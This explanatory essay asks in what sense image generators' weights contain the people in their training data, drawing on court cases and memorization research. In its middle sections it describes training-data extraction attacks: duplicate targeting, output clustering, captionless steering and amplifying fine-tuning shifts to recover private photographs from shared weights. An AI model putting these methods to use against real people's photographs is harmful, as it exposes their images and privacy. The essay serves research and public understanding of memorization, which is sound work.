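# In what sense do trained weights contain the individuals in their training data?

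## What image-generator weights are, and what it could mean for a person to be in them

An image generator is a program that makes new pictures, usually from a written description. Developers build one by training a neural network on a vast collection of captioned pictures, many of them photographs of real people. During training, they adjust the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer keeps these weights when training ends.

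Courts are now considering whether anything of the training photographs remains in the weights. A group of artists told a US court that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, contains compressed copies of billions of pictures. The court dismissed that theory in its first ruling (Sookman, 2024), but the case continues, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows such suits, lists a summary judgment hearing for February 17, 2027. In a newer suit, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that Elon Musk's company xAI included pictures of her abuse in its datasets and generated new ones depicting her, according to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (2026). Developers of image generators respond to the general charge that models contain pictures by saying that a trained model holds only learned patterns.

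### How training sets the weights

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means its developers trained it to remove noise from images. Noise is random pixel values, like the static on an untuned television. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes et al., 2023) describes such models as nothing more than image denoisers, which matches how they are trained.

Take one photograph, of a woman in a red coat, together with its caption. The training program picks a noise level at random and mixes the photograph with static:

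$$x' = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $\varepsilon$ is the static, and $a_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise level $t$ rises. At $a_t = 0.9$ the mixture is about 0.95 of the photograph plus 0.32 of the static, and the woman is still easy to make out. At $a_t = 0.1$ the proportions swap and she is barely visible. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, which a separate text encoder has turned into numbers, and it outputs an estimate of the static. The program squares the difference between this estimate and the static it added, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

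The static is different every time, so memorising it would not help the network. The network can tell static from picture only to the extent that its weights capture what pictures are like, such as that sleeves join a coat at the shoulder or that eyes come in pairs. The caption further limits what the picture could show, which is how the network learns to link words to shapes and colours.

The High Court judgment in London in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) gives the fullest plain account of the training routine as Stability's developers ran it, reproducing a technical primer that both sides had agreed. Stable Diffusion compresses each picture into a smaller numerical form before adding any noise. It also learns in batches, which means the program adds up the nudges from a small group of pictures and applies the total. The nudge from the photograph of the woman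 in the red coat is therefore added to nudges from unrelated pictures, some of which push the weights the other way. The program does not come back to her photograph until it has been through all the rest, unless the dataset holds duplicates of it. The weights move consistently only where many pictures push them in the same direction.

To generate a picture, the user types a prompt and the program starts from pure static. The same network estimates which part of it is noise, given the prompt. The program removes some of that noise, mixes in a little fresh static, and repeats these steps until a picture emerges. Different starting static gives a different picture. The program doesn't use the training images during generation, so they need not still exist. A user can also start from their own picture with noise added to it.

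### The weights file, and why it shows no pictures

Stable Diffusion's first public versions came out in August 2022, and anyone could download the weights as a single 3.44-gigabyte file, separate from the code that runs them. The file holds long arrays of numbers, 890 million by Carlini and colleagues' count, and each number sets how strongly one part of the network acts on another. The file has no entry for any photograph. Each training step adjusted the same numbers, so whatever the woman in the red coat contributed is spread through the file and mixed with everybody else's contribution. The file is also too small to hold all the pictures, since an expert witness put the dataset behind the model at around 220 terabytes.

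The experts on both sides of the London case agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images. They also agreed that the model can produce pictures nearly identical to a training image, which they called memorized images. These findings are compatible. A photograph in a zip archive is also unrecognizable to someone who reads the archive as text, but the right program can recover it whole. Unlike a zip archive, however, a weights file has no index and no reliable way to unpack it. The usual way to find out whether a picture is recoverable is to run the model many times and compare its outputs with the training images.

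Getty Images, the photo agency that brought the case, never argued that the weights store its photographs. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that Getty could have argued that the weights "effectively" store the works, as patterns or as some kind of residue. So the judge's statement that the model does not store its training data rests partly on a point neither side disputed.

The legal scholars Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* that if a model outputs a near-exact copy of a training item, training put the copy there and the output only reveals it. They reject the view that a model is a box of abstract statistics and that any copying happens when a user prompts it. The best reply they quote is a joke about text models by the economist Tyler Cowen, that a toothpick contains today's *New York Times* if you measure its length precisely enough,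 convert the number to binary, and translate that into English.

The joke has a point, because a sufficiently elaborate instruction can contain the content itself. We can tell the cases apart by asking where the detail in the output came from. In the toothpick case, it came from the reader, whose choice of measurement and translation already contains the newspaper. A three-word prompt cannot specify the folds of a coat and the exact fall of light on a face, so if the output reproduces them, the weights supplied them.

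### What "contain" could mean

Behind the claim that a model contains someone there may be any of four facts.

- A recoverable copy exists when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a particular training image.
- Influence exists when the weights differ from what they would have been had training left out that image, or that person.
- Identity retrieval happens when a name or description, with no photograph supplied, brings up the person's recognizable face.
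- Depiction from input happens when a user supplies a photograph and the model makes new pictures of the person in it.

An image generator can retrieve a person's identity without a recoverable copy of a training image. When Carlini and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an easily recognizable picture that was not a near-copy of any training image. When they entered the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, it produced an almost exact copy of a portrait of her from the training data. In that output, her name retrieved her face only by retrieving a photograph, and the result doesn't show whether the model could also have depicted her from another angle.

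Influence is a much weaker claim. Almost every picture used in training moved the weights by some amount, however small, so a developer concedes little by admitting influence, and a plaintiff who proves it still hasn't shown that anyone can get anything out of the weights.

An image generator that can depict a person from a supplied photograph may not contain that person at all. Lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, who represent young plaintiffs suing xAI and Stability AI, describe a man who used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of a girl from her eighth-grade graduation photograph. On that account, the photograph carried her face into the system, and the weights supplied general knowledge of bodies, lighting and how a face looks when it turns, which they could have supplied for anyone. The same weights would work on a child born after training ended. Carlini and colleagues exclude such cases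 in their formal definition, which counts an image as extractable only if the extraction method does not receive that image as an input.

If the person in the uploaded photograph was also in the training data, the output may draw on both, and a viewer cannot tell from the output alone how much came from each. A user who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of images, often of one person. Unlike uploading a picture, fine-tuning changes the weights. The result is a new weights file in which the person has influence and may be retrievable by name, even if the original file held nothing of them.

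None of the four describes what a company's product will show, since a filter can block a celebrity's name, or check each output against a list before releasing it, without changing the weights.

### Four people to try it on

People who argue about "people in the training data" usually have only one sort of person in mind, generally the sort that suits their argument. It helps to distinguish four throughout: a celebrity with thousands of training photographs; a private person with one photograph that has been copied widely across the web; a private person with one photograph that was used once in training; and a person with no photograph in the training data. The table shows what one would expect for each before examining the evidence closely.

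| | Recoverable copy | Influence | Identity retrieval | Depiction from input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity, thousands of photographs | Possible, for a much-copied picture | Yes | Likely | Yes |
| Private person, one much-copied photograph | Possible | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Private person, one photograph used once | Unlikely | Yes, but tiny | Unlikely | Yes |
| Person with no photograph in training | No | No | Only by chance resemblance | Yes |

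The guesses about copies rest on duplication. Carlini and colleagues searched mainly among duplicated images because earlier work had found these to be orders of magnitude more likely to be memorized. Fame alone should therefore not make any one picture recoverable. Training on thousands of photographs of a star in different clothes and light reinforces the face but very little of any single frame. A private person's one viral photograph repeats the same frame, so by this measure the private person could be worse off than the star.

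Identity retrieval, by contrast, should work better for people who appear in more captioned photographs, and there is already some evidence that it does. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan et al., 2026) tested four image models on 1,269 people with Wikipedia entries, from the very famous to the obscure, by having each model draw each person from the name alone. The prompt "Jodie Foster" produced her likeness, while "Jolie Fuster", a similar name invented for the study, produced a plausible stranger with features that such a name suggests. The likeness between drawn and real faces rose with the number of views a person's Wikipedia page received, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the model. These correlations are moderate, and page views are only a proxy for how many captioned photographs of a person were in the training data. Still, even the obscure people in the set are public enough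 to have an encyclopedia entry, and most private people are much less public than that.

One entry in the table is "unclear" because the Lotz example does not show whether a model trained on many copies of one photograph beside a name learns the person's face or only that photograph.

The last column is "yes" in every row, including the one for the person who was never in the training data. A definition of being in a model is hard to defend if it applies equally to people whose photographs were used in training and people whose photographs were not, though this does not make the harm any smaller.

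### The image, the information and the person

People making these arguments shift between different meanings of "contain". They also shift between three things the model is supposed to contain, which the law generally treats separately.

Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer or an agency, not to the person pictured. That is why the London case could run to hundreds of paragraphs about photographs, many of them of people, without any of those people being a party. Information about a person, such as the shape of their jaw or the name that goes with their face, is not tied to a particular picture. It can survive in the weights even when no single photograph does, as with the Obama picture, and it can be wrong. If a model is given the name of a real but obscure person and invents a face, it has produced false information about someone of whom it may hold no image.

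The person is neither of these, since no file contains a human being. But people can be recognized in a picture and hurt by it, even if the weights used to make it contained nothing about them beforehand.

Public accounts of the xAI suit mix different senses in which a person could be in a model's weights. CyberScoop reports in one sentence that the suit accuses the company of training Grok on real images and videos of child abuse, and in another that the victims say the model was trained on "their child abuse". The second phrase may be truer to what a survivor feels has happened, but an experiment on weights can look only for the pictures or for information drawn from them. According to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026), the suit alleges that Grok "drew on" existing material to produce new images of the plaintiff, and also that xAI designed Grok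 to alter real photographs. "Drew on" could mean that training had left something of the material in the weights, or that the model altered a picture a user had uploaded. Evidence for one of these would do little to prove the other, because checking the first requires examining the training data and the weights, while checking the second requires a record of what the user sent.

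## Training images that can be recovered from a model

A recoverable copy is the easiest to demonstrate of the four things people may mean when they say that a model contains someone. A researcher generates an image with the model, and anyone can compare it with the photograph from the training data. The hard parts are deciding how similar the two must be and what to conclude when no copy is found.

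### How close a copy has to be

A text model can output a memorized poem word for word. An image generator will almost never match a photograph pixel for pixel, so anyone who wants to count copies has to choose a measure of distance and a cut-off. Carlini and colleagues mostly used the root-mean-square difference between the pixel values of the two pictures:

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

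Here $a$ and $b$ are the pictures, each written as $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. Identical pictures are at distance 0. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it about 0.02 from the original. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz that Stable Diffusion generated was 0.031 from the original, while the generated picture of Barack Obama was more than 0.3 from the nearest training images.

They call an image $x$ *extractable* from a model $f_\theta$ if some efficient procedure $A$, without being given $x$, produces an output $\hat{x}=A(f_\theta)$ with $\ell(x,\hat{x})\le\delta$, where $\ell$ is the chosen distance and $\delta$ the cut-off. The image is *$(k,\ell,\delta)$-eidetically memorized* if it is extractable and the training data contain at most $k$ images within $\delta$ of it, counting the image itself.

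The number $k$ matters a good deal to the people in the pictures. If a company's logo appears ten thousand times in the training data, it isn't surprising that the model can redraw it. A private person would worry about the case $k=1$, where the model reproduces a photograph that appears in the data only once.

Cooper and Grimmelmann use separate terms for what is in a model and how it gets out. They call a training image memorized if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of it from the model by any means, of which prompting is the most common. A model regurgitates an image when it outputs a near-exact copy, whether or not the user wanted one, and this is also extraction if the user was trying to get the copy. Every regurgitated image was therefore memorized, but the model may never output a memorized image. They compare this, with some reservations, to Google Books, which holds scans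 of whole books but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search results.

Cooper and Grimmelmann use "reconstruction" for every way of getting a copy out of a model, whereas Carlini and colleagues use "data reconstruction" more narrowly, for completing an image when the attacker already has part of it.

### The 2023 experiment

The best-known extraction experiment is the one Carlini and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The experiment is old, but lawyers on both sides of the copyright cases still cite it, and most later studies build on it.

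The training set held 160 million captioned images, too many to compare pair by pair at full size. The researchers first used CLIP, a network that reduces a picture to 512 numbers so that similar pictures get similar numbers, to find the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates. They kept the captions of those images.

They then gave the model each caption 500 times, with different random starting noise each time, which produced 175 million pictures. To generate that many, they used fewer and larger denoising steps, which somewhat reduced picture quality.

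The researchers then looked for repetition. Different static normally gives a different picture, so if many runs with one caption give the same picture, the model is probably reproducing something from its training data. For each caption, the researchers linked any two outputs that were nearly identical, and they flagged the caption if at least ten outputs were all linked to one another. Unrelated pictures with the same grey background were close by the ordinary distance measure, so the researchers cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the tiles that matched worst. This method is a form of membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour what was in its training data. It used captions but no training images.

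The researchers then compared the flagged pictures with the training set and found 94 within a distance of 0.15 of a training image. They checked the top thousand candidates by eye and found 13 more that were plainly near-copies, for a total of 107. Later writers usually give the figure as 109.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" repeated the search on Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public, using only the 1,000 most-duplicated images in its training data. The paper also tried to extract outliers from both models. It scored each training image by its average CLIP distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours and targeted the images with the highest scores.

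| Model | Most-duplicated images tried | Recovered | Most unusual images tried | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 350,000 | 107 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 | 23 | 500 | 3 |

The three unusual images from Imagen each appeared only once in the training data. They are the most important entry in the table for a private person, because they show that a large model can memorize a picture from a single copy.

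Carlini and colleagues concluded that Imagen memorizes far more than Stable Diffusion, and suggested this was because Imagen is bigger and was trained for longer on fewer images. The difference is probably real, since they recovered no outliers from Stable Diffusion. But the figures for duplicated images exaggerate it, because the 1,000 images tested on Imagen were the most duplicated in its training data, while the 350,000 tested on Stable Diffusion included images much further down the ranking by duplication.

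A recognizable person was the main subject of 58 percent of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion, or about sixty pictures. Another 17 percent were mostly products for sale, and 14 percent were logos or posters. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, but the search started from duplicates, so it was unlikely to find much else. In a set of 160 million images, a hundred copies make up less than one image in a million.

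### What the count of 107 means

One court filing cited the experiment as evidence that extraction had largely failed, because only 109 of 175 million generated images were copies. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, says 175 million is the wrong denominator. The researchers tested 350,000 training images and generated 500 images for each, so the denominator should be 350,000. This changes the rate from one in 1.6 million to roughly one in 3,300. The filing's fraction also mixes units, because the 109 are distinct training images and the 175 million are outputs. The sorting rule required at least ten matching outputs per caption, so more than a thousand outputs must have been copies.

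Carlini does not want anyone to use one in 3,300 as a rate either. He and his colleagues wanted cases that nobody could dispute, so they set a strict distance threshold, knowing they would miss many memorized images. They were also interested in privacy, and he says a search designed around copyright might have found much more. The result is a lower bound on the number of images this model had memorized.

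*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) compares the Carlini experiment with two other early studies, which show how much the count depends on a study's design. In one, Somepalli and colleagues took 9,000 images at random from the 12 million that Stability used in the last rounds of training, generated one image from each caption, and found copied content in 170 outputs, or nearly 2 percent. That is much higher than one in 3,300, partly because they also counted a copied object in the foreground or background of an otherwise new picture. A typical image in their sample had about 11 copies in the training data. Often the caption of one image produced a copy of a different memorized image.

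Webster (2023) found that a single denoising step is enough to sort the candidates, because a memorized image already has crisp edges at that point, while an ordinary one is still a blur. From 2 million heavily duplicated image-caption pairs, Webster picked 30,000 this way and found 153 copied images.

An average over a whole dataset gives very little information about any one person or photograph in it. The sixty or so people whose photographs were recovered from Stable Diffusion are no less exposed because most of the other 160 million images were not. Finding out whether a particular photograph can be recovered from a model requires testing that photograph on that model.

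### Copies of part of a picture

Webster also noticed that some outputs matched a training image everywhere except in one region. Yarkoni and colleagues traced these to online shops that print designs to order. Such a shop photographs a person in a plain T-shirt once, and its software pastes thousands of designs onto that photograph. The training data therefore contain many images of the same person in the same pose, but tools that look for duplicates often miss them because no two files are identical.

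Yarkoni and colleagues found these templates without using the training set or its captions. They collected 108 product phrases from March 2021 versions of shopping sites, added a word or two such as "Floral" or "blue" before each, and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They masked out the printed area and looked for images that matched everywhere else, then traced the originals with Google Lens and by browsing the shops. Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one template, for a total of 67 templates.

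Some of the templates included people. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face, and the researchers could identify another person by name. This is a different privacy problem from the Lotz case, where the prompt was her name. A user who asks for a T-shirt hasn't asked for anyone's face, and will probably assume that the model made it up.

The standard here is looser than in the 2023 experiment and relies on human judgment. To check it, Yarkoni and colleagues showed 70 volunteers 56 source images beside generated pictures, and the volunteers largely agreed about which pictures contained copied elements. The volunteers came from the researchers' own circles, but this probably matters little because the question was simple.

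Partial copying can also mix features of different people. One output combined a tattoo from one real photograph with hair from another. A measure that compares whole pictures would count this output as new. It is hard to say whose picture it is, though the person with the tattoo might well recognize it.

It is not clear how often this happens in ordinary use. Yarkoni and colleagues found that their product phrases were rare in logs of real prompts, appearing in 818 of 1.8 million prompts for Stable Diffusion and 12,706 of 7.13 million for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. When they ran 35 short prompts picked from these, 15 produced a copied template.

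### Extraction without captions, and from fine-tuned models

These searches all needed the right text prompt. Some diffusion models take no text, and many researchers considered them fairly safe for that reason. In *SIDE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extract images from these models by using the model's own outputs to make substitutes for captions. They generate a large batch of pictures, group the similar ones, discard the loose groups, and train a small add-on that steers the model towards one group at a time. The tight groups tend to lie where the model has memorized something. The extraction uses no training photographs, so any it recovers must have come from the weights.

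This method recovered training faces from a model trained on part of CelebA, a research collection of celebrity photographs. It reportedly often works better than using captions, even on models that accept them. The main version requires access to the weights, but an extension requires only the ability to query the model. Because the method picks its target group at random, it recovers whichever images the model has memorized, not those of a chosen person.

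The recovery rate is far higher for fine-tuned models. Many people fine-tune an image generator on a handful of pictures and share the weights on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Fine-tuning shifts the model's output toward those pictures. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025) compared fine-tuned models with their originals, exaggerated this shift, generated many images, and grouped them to find the most likely training images. In most cases they recovered about 20 percent of the fine-tuning images, including from weights that strangers had posted online.

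The test sets included paintings and everyday subjects, so the figure may not carry over exactly to faces. Suppose it did, and someone fine-tuned a model on ten photographs of a colleague and posted the weights. A person who downloaded the weights could then recover about two of the photographs without access to the originals.

Image autoregressive models, an alternative to diffusion models, build a picture piece by piece and predict each piece from the earlier ones, much as a text model predicts the next word. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, gave several of these models the beginnings of training images and let them finish each one. They tried 5,000 candidate images per model and recovered 698 from the most vulnerable model, 36 from another and 5 from a third. They recovered none from smaller versions of the same models.

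None of these is an extraction under the strict definition, because the procedure receives part of the image. Carlini and colleagues call this data reconstruction. The result still shows that something was in the weights, since the same procedure completed no images from a control set the models had never trained on. In principle, someone with only a cropped version of a photograph could recover the rest this way. Kowalczuk and colleagues' comparison with Stable Diffusion is less convincing. They compare their 698 images with 50 from the 2023 experiment, but 50 is only the number that Carlini and colleagues could identify without a false positive, and the diffusion model was not given part of each image.

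### Detectors, and the lack of tests on new models

Much of the work from 2026 tries to detect a copy while the model is producing it. A text-to-image model estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and the difference between the two estimates steers the picture towards the prompt. This difference is unusually large for a memorized caption. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) uses the direction of the difference as well as its size, and can flag a caption from pure noise, before the model has drawn anything. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the picture changes at each step and compares this with the range for about 50 ordinary generations. Its detector almost never ranks an ordinary picture as more suspicious than a copy,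 and when pictures outside this range were pulled back into it, the model produced no memorized images.

Gu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TACO*, distinguish copying a whole image from copying one region, as when a model repeatedly generates the same memorized object in front of walls of different colours. They map the part of the picture that the model is copying, so that a developer can alter that part and leave the rest alone.

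These strong results come from versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022, and largely from captions that researchers already knew would produce copies. A detector can do much worse on less familiar cases. When Yarkoni and colleagues tried another published detector on their T-shirts and rugs, it was right 59.5 percent of the time, and its accompanying method for preventing copies only reduced the number of product phrases that produced a copy from 28 to 22. Preventing an output also doesn't change the weights. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) presents its method as a safeguard during generation, for a model whose weights may still hold memorized information.

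Hardly any extraction tests have been published for image generators released in 2025 and 2026. The newest models that Yarkoni and colleagues tested were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX-schnell and Midjourney 6.1, all from 2024. They found some copying in each, though less than in the older models, and gave no counts. In one case Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced a template but still drew a person in the pose from the original photograph.

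The gap exists partly because anyone could check Stable Diffusion's outputs against its public training set, while Midjourney and the companies behind the big chatbots do not disclose their training data. So nobody outside those companies can say how many photographs are recoverable from the image generators that most people now use. Newer models may reveal fewer photographs, because developers know about the problem and remove duplicates, or more, because larger models have tended to memorize more.

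### What a success proves, and what a failure leaves open

A successful extraction is strong evidence that the weights held the picture, because neither a short prompt nor luck can supply its details. Carlini writes of the Lotz portrait that "There just is no other explanation". Whether the law should call the weights a copy is a separate question, which Lemley and Cooper regard as unsettled in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

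A close match is good evidence of copying only if it is distinctive. Carlini and colleagues trained 16 small models on CIFAR-10, a research set of tiny pictures. Among a million outputs, nearly all of those within 0.05 of a training image were blue skies or green landscapes, because blue skies are all close to one another. They therefore divided each output's distance to the nearest training image by half its average distance to the 50 nearest. A sky that is 0.06 from its nearest neighbour and about as far from the others scores around 2. A picture that is 0.07 from one training image and more than 0.2 from the rest scores below 0.7 and counts as a copy. By this measure they recovered 1,280 images, or 2.5 percent of the set, including some that had no duplicates. Faces call for the same caution, since a plain passport-style portrait resembles thousands of others. A close match on pose and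 background is therefore weaker evidence of copying than a match on an odd shadow or a crooked collar.

A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because an image is defined as extractable if any efficient procedure can recover it. A failure rules out only the procedure that someone tried. For example, after the search through 175 million pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Yarkoni and colleagues generated 11,400 more from the same weights and found real people whom the earlier method was not designed to catch.

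Failed attempts to recover an image are still useful evidence. If a careful team with full access to the weights can't recover a photograph, a casual user is unlikely to produce it by accident, and for many practical purposes that is what matters. File size also limits how many images the weights can contain. The 3.44-gigabyte file has room for about 21 bytes per image across the 160 million training images, so the weights can hold whole copies of at most a small fraction of them. We can't tell from the file size which images those might be.

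### Who is exposed

These experiments provide no evidence that fame alone makes a celebrity's picture recoverable. The Lotz portrait was her Wikipedia profile picture, the kind of file that other sites copy, and a star may have a few such pictures.

The people in the T-shirt pictures are real examples of the private person with one much-copied photograph. Software spread each photograph across the web, and prompting the model with a product name can now reproduce the person's face. They may not know this, and they might not find out by searching for exact duplicates of the photograph. However, a photograph that has been copied many times can't always be recovered. For most of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, 500 attempts per image produced no copy that the researchers could identify.

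A model seems unlikely to reveal a private person's photograph that was used only once in training, but the evidence is thinnest for this case. In large diffusion models, Carlini and colleagues looked for duplicated images and outliers, not ordinary portraits that appear once. Their results suggest that unusual photographs are at more risk than plain ones, and many of the images that Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered also had untypical backgrounds. An image is unusual in this sense if it is unlike the rest of the training data, and such images may be sensitive. Carlini and colleagues mention that LAION, the public web collection behind Stable Diffusion, contained medical images of several patients that had been released by mistake, and a clinical photograph could easily be an outlier among millions of product shots and wedding portraits.

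Her position is also very different if someone fine-tunes a model on her pictures. Each picture is then one of perhaps a dozen training images instead of one of 160 million, and whoever makes the fine-tuned model may post it for anyone to download.

If the training data contains no photograph of a person, no copy of one can be recovered from the model, whatever the model can draw. Few people can be sure the data contains no photograph of them, because it may include one from a friend's album or a shop's catalogue without their knowledge.

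## How an image gets stored in the weights, and whether it can be removed

Stable Diffusion's file is far too small to store all its training pictures, but that doesn't rule out it storing some of them.

### The capacity calculation

The usual version of the argument takes 860 million weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, and divides them among 2.3 billion training images:

$$\frac{860\ \text{million}\times 2\ \text{bytes}}{2.3\ \text{billion images}}\approx 0.75\ \text{bytes per image}$$

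That is six bits per image, which is enough to pick one item from a list of 64 and hopeless for describing a face.

The inputs are reasonably accurate. The first public file was 3.44 gigabytes, or 860 million numbers at four bytes each, which is close to Carlini and colleagues' count of 890 million. The 16-bit version is the same set of weights, rounded to half the size. The 2.3 billion is the usual figure for the English-captioned part of LAION. It is consistent with the expert estimate of 220 terabytes for the dataset, which works out to about 96 kilobytes per picture, an ordinary size for a photograph on the web. Even with Carlini and colleagues' smaller training set, an equal share of the weights is 21 bytes per image, far too small to hold a picture.

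But the weights don't have to devote equal space to every picture. At 10 kilobytes each, the hundred or so images that researchers recovered in 2023 would take up about one megabyte, less than a thousandth of the 16-bit file. Ten kilobytes makes a rather poor JPEG, but even at 100 kilobytes each, the images would take up well under 1 percent. If the weights only stored 10-kilobyte pictures, they would have room for 172,000 of them, or one in every 13,000 training images.

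### How many bits a weight can hold

A 16-bit weight may store fewer than 16 bits of training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the amount in small text models in *How much do language models memorize?* They generated random strings of 64 symbols from an alphabet of 2,048, so each string carried 704 bits of information and no string helped to predict another. After training a model on the strings for a million steps, they measured how much it had stored by calculating how many fewer bits it would take to write the strings down with the model's help than without it.

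The total saving rose with the number of strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, Stable Diffusion could hold about 39,000 pictures of 10 kilobytes each. This estimate is unreliable because the 3.6 figure comes from text models and may not apply even to other text models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight from a similar test on different models of the same general type. At that rate, Stable Diffusion could hold fewer than 9,000 of these pictures.

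A diffusion model also has a different task, estimating static, and it learns from photographs rather than random strings. A model that already represents faces in general needs to store only what sets one photograph apart, which could take fewer bits than a JPEG. But Stable Diffusion needs most of its weights for general knowledge of what things look like, while the small text models had only the strings to learn. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent figure for a large image generator. Any figure in this range would leave room for thousands of pictures but not billions.

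Morris and colleagues' definition of memorization may be more useful here than their number:

$$\text{mem}(x)=H(x\mid\theta)-H(x\mid\theta,\hat\theta)$$

$H(x\mid\theta)$ is the length of the shortest description of an item $x$ for someone who has a general reference model $\theta$ of that kind of data. The other term is the length for someone who also has the trained model $\hat\theta$. Suppose the photograph of the woman in the red coat takes 10,000 bytes to describe with a good general model of photographs, and 9,900 bytes with Stable Diffusion's weights as well. The weights then hold 100 bytes about that particular photograph, much less than a copy. Under this definition, containment is a matter of degree, and an extraction experiment finds only the extreme cases.

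### Why perfect training would copy everything

The training routine rewards a network for estimating the static in a noisy picture, or equivalently for guessing the clean picture underneath. For a finite set of training pictures $x_1, x_2, \dots$ there is an exact formula for the best possible guess. In the notation used earlier, where $x'$ is the noisy picture and $a_t$ falls as the noise rises, it is a weighted average of the training pictures:

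$$\hat{x}(x')=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x'-\sqrt{a_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)$$

When there is a lot of noise, many training pictures get similar shares $w_i$ and the guess is a blur, but with little noise, one picture gets nearly all of the share. Suppose $a_t=0.99$, and a small noisy picture lies at squared distance 31 from one (slightly dimmed) training picture and 32 from another. The closer one gets a share $e^{50}$ times larger, so the guess is almost exactly the closer picture. A generator that followed this formula would always end on a training image.

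A model with a perfect score on its training task would only reproduce its training set. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that such a model could avoid this only if its training set grew exponentially with the number of pixels, which no real one does. Image generators produce new pictures because training stops well short of a perfect score.

One reason is that a network with too few weights for the number of pictures can't represent the perfect solution, which has a separate spike around each training picture. Instead, it learns a smooth approximation that hardly depends on any one picture. The other reason is that even a network large enough to represent the spikes learns the smooth approximation long before it learns them.

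Bonnaire and colleagues measured the delay between a network learning to generate good pictures and starting to copy its training images. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity portraits from CelebA, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and counted one as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With a network of 4 million weights, picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many portraits they used. Copies began to appear later when there were more portraits, after roughly 300 steps per portrait. With 1,000 portraits, a developer could therefore stop anywhere between 100,000 and 300,000 steps and get good faces that were not copies. With 10,000 portraits, the developer could stop as late as about 3 million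 steps.

Each step used up to 512 portraits, so by the time copying began, each portrait had gone through training about 150,000 times. But repetition doesn't fully explain why larger sets delay copying. The delay remained when the researchers used the entire set at every step, so that each portrait appeared once per step regardless of the set's size. Wider networks reached both stages sooner, which may be part of why larger models tend to memorize more.

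*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that, even with the small pictures of CIFAR-10, it was hard to find a setup in which a model both made decent images and memorized its training images within a feasible amount of training. The paper conjectures that in most practical cases memorization would take longer than any reasonable training run.

The theory describes what happens to a dataset as a whole, but a few pictures can behave very differently from the rest. If its prediction held for every picture, Stable Diffusion should not have memorized any.

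### Which pictures a model copies

*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) explains how the same model can copy some pictures and invent others. In the formula above, a picture with close neighbours shares its influence with them, and the model blends them into something new. If a picture has no close neighbours, the model has nothing to blend it with and copies it.

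Let $P$ be the number of training pictures, and let $p(x)$ be the chance that a picture drawn at random from the same source is a neighbour of $x$, meaning that it falls within a certain distance of $x$. The expected number of neighbours in the training set is $P\,p(x)$. In an idealized version of the problem, Merger and Goldt prove that a model copies around $x$ if this number is vanishingly small and generalizes if it is very large. Suppose only one picture in a million resembles an odd photograph. A training set of 100,000 will probably contain no neighbours of that photograph, while a set of a billion should contain about a thousand.

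They tested the idea on models trained with subsets of CIFAR-10 and CelebA, scoring each training image by its distance to its ten nearest neighbours. The models copied isolated images more, and as the training sets grew, copying disappeared first where images were crowded together. The CIFAR-10 models copied trucks and cars more than aeroplanes and ships, probably because so many of the aeroplane and ship images share a plain blue background. The CelebA models copied people in hats more than people without them. The change from copying to not copying was gradual, without the sharp threshold the theory predicts. Pixel distance is also a crude measure of likeness, since a large generator works with a compressed form of each image, and an image's nearest neighbours in that form may not be its nearest neighbours in pixels.

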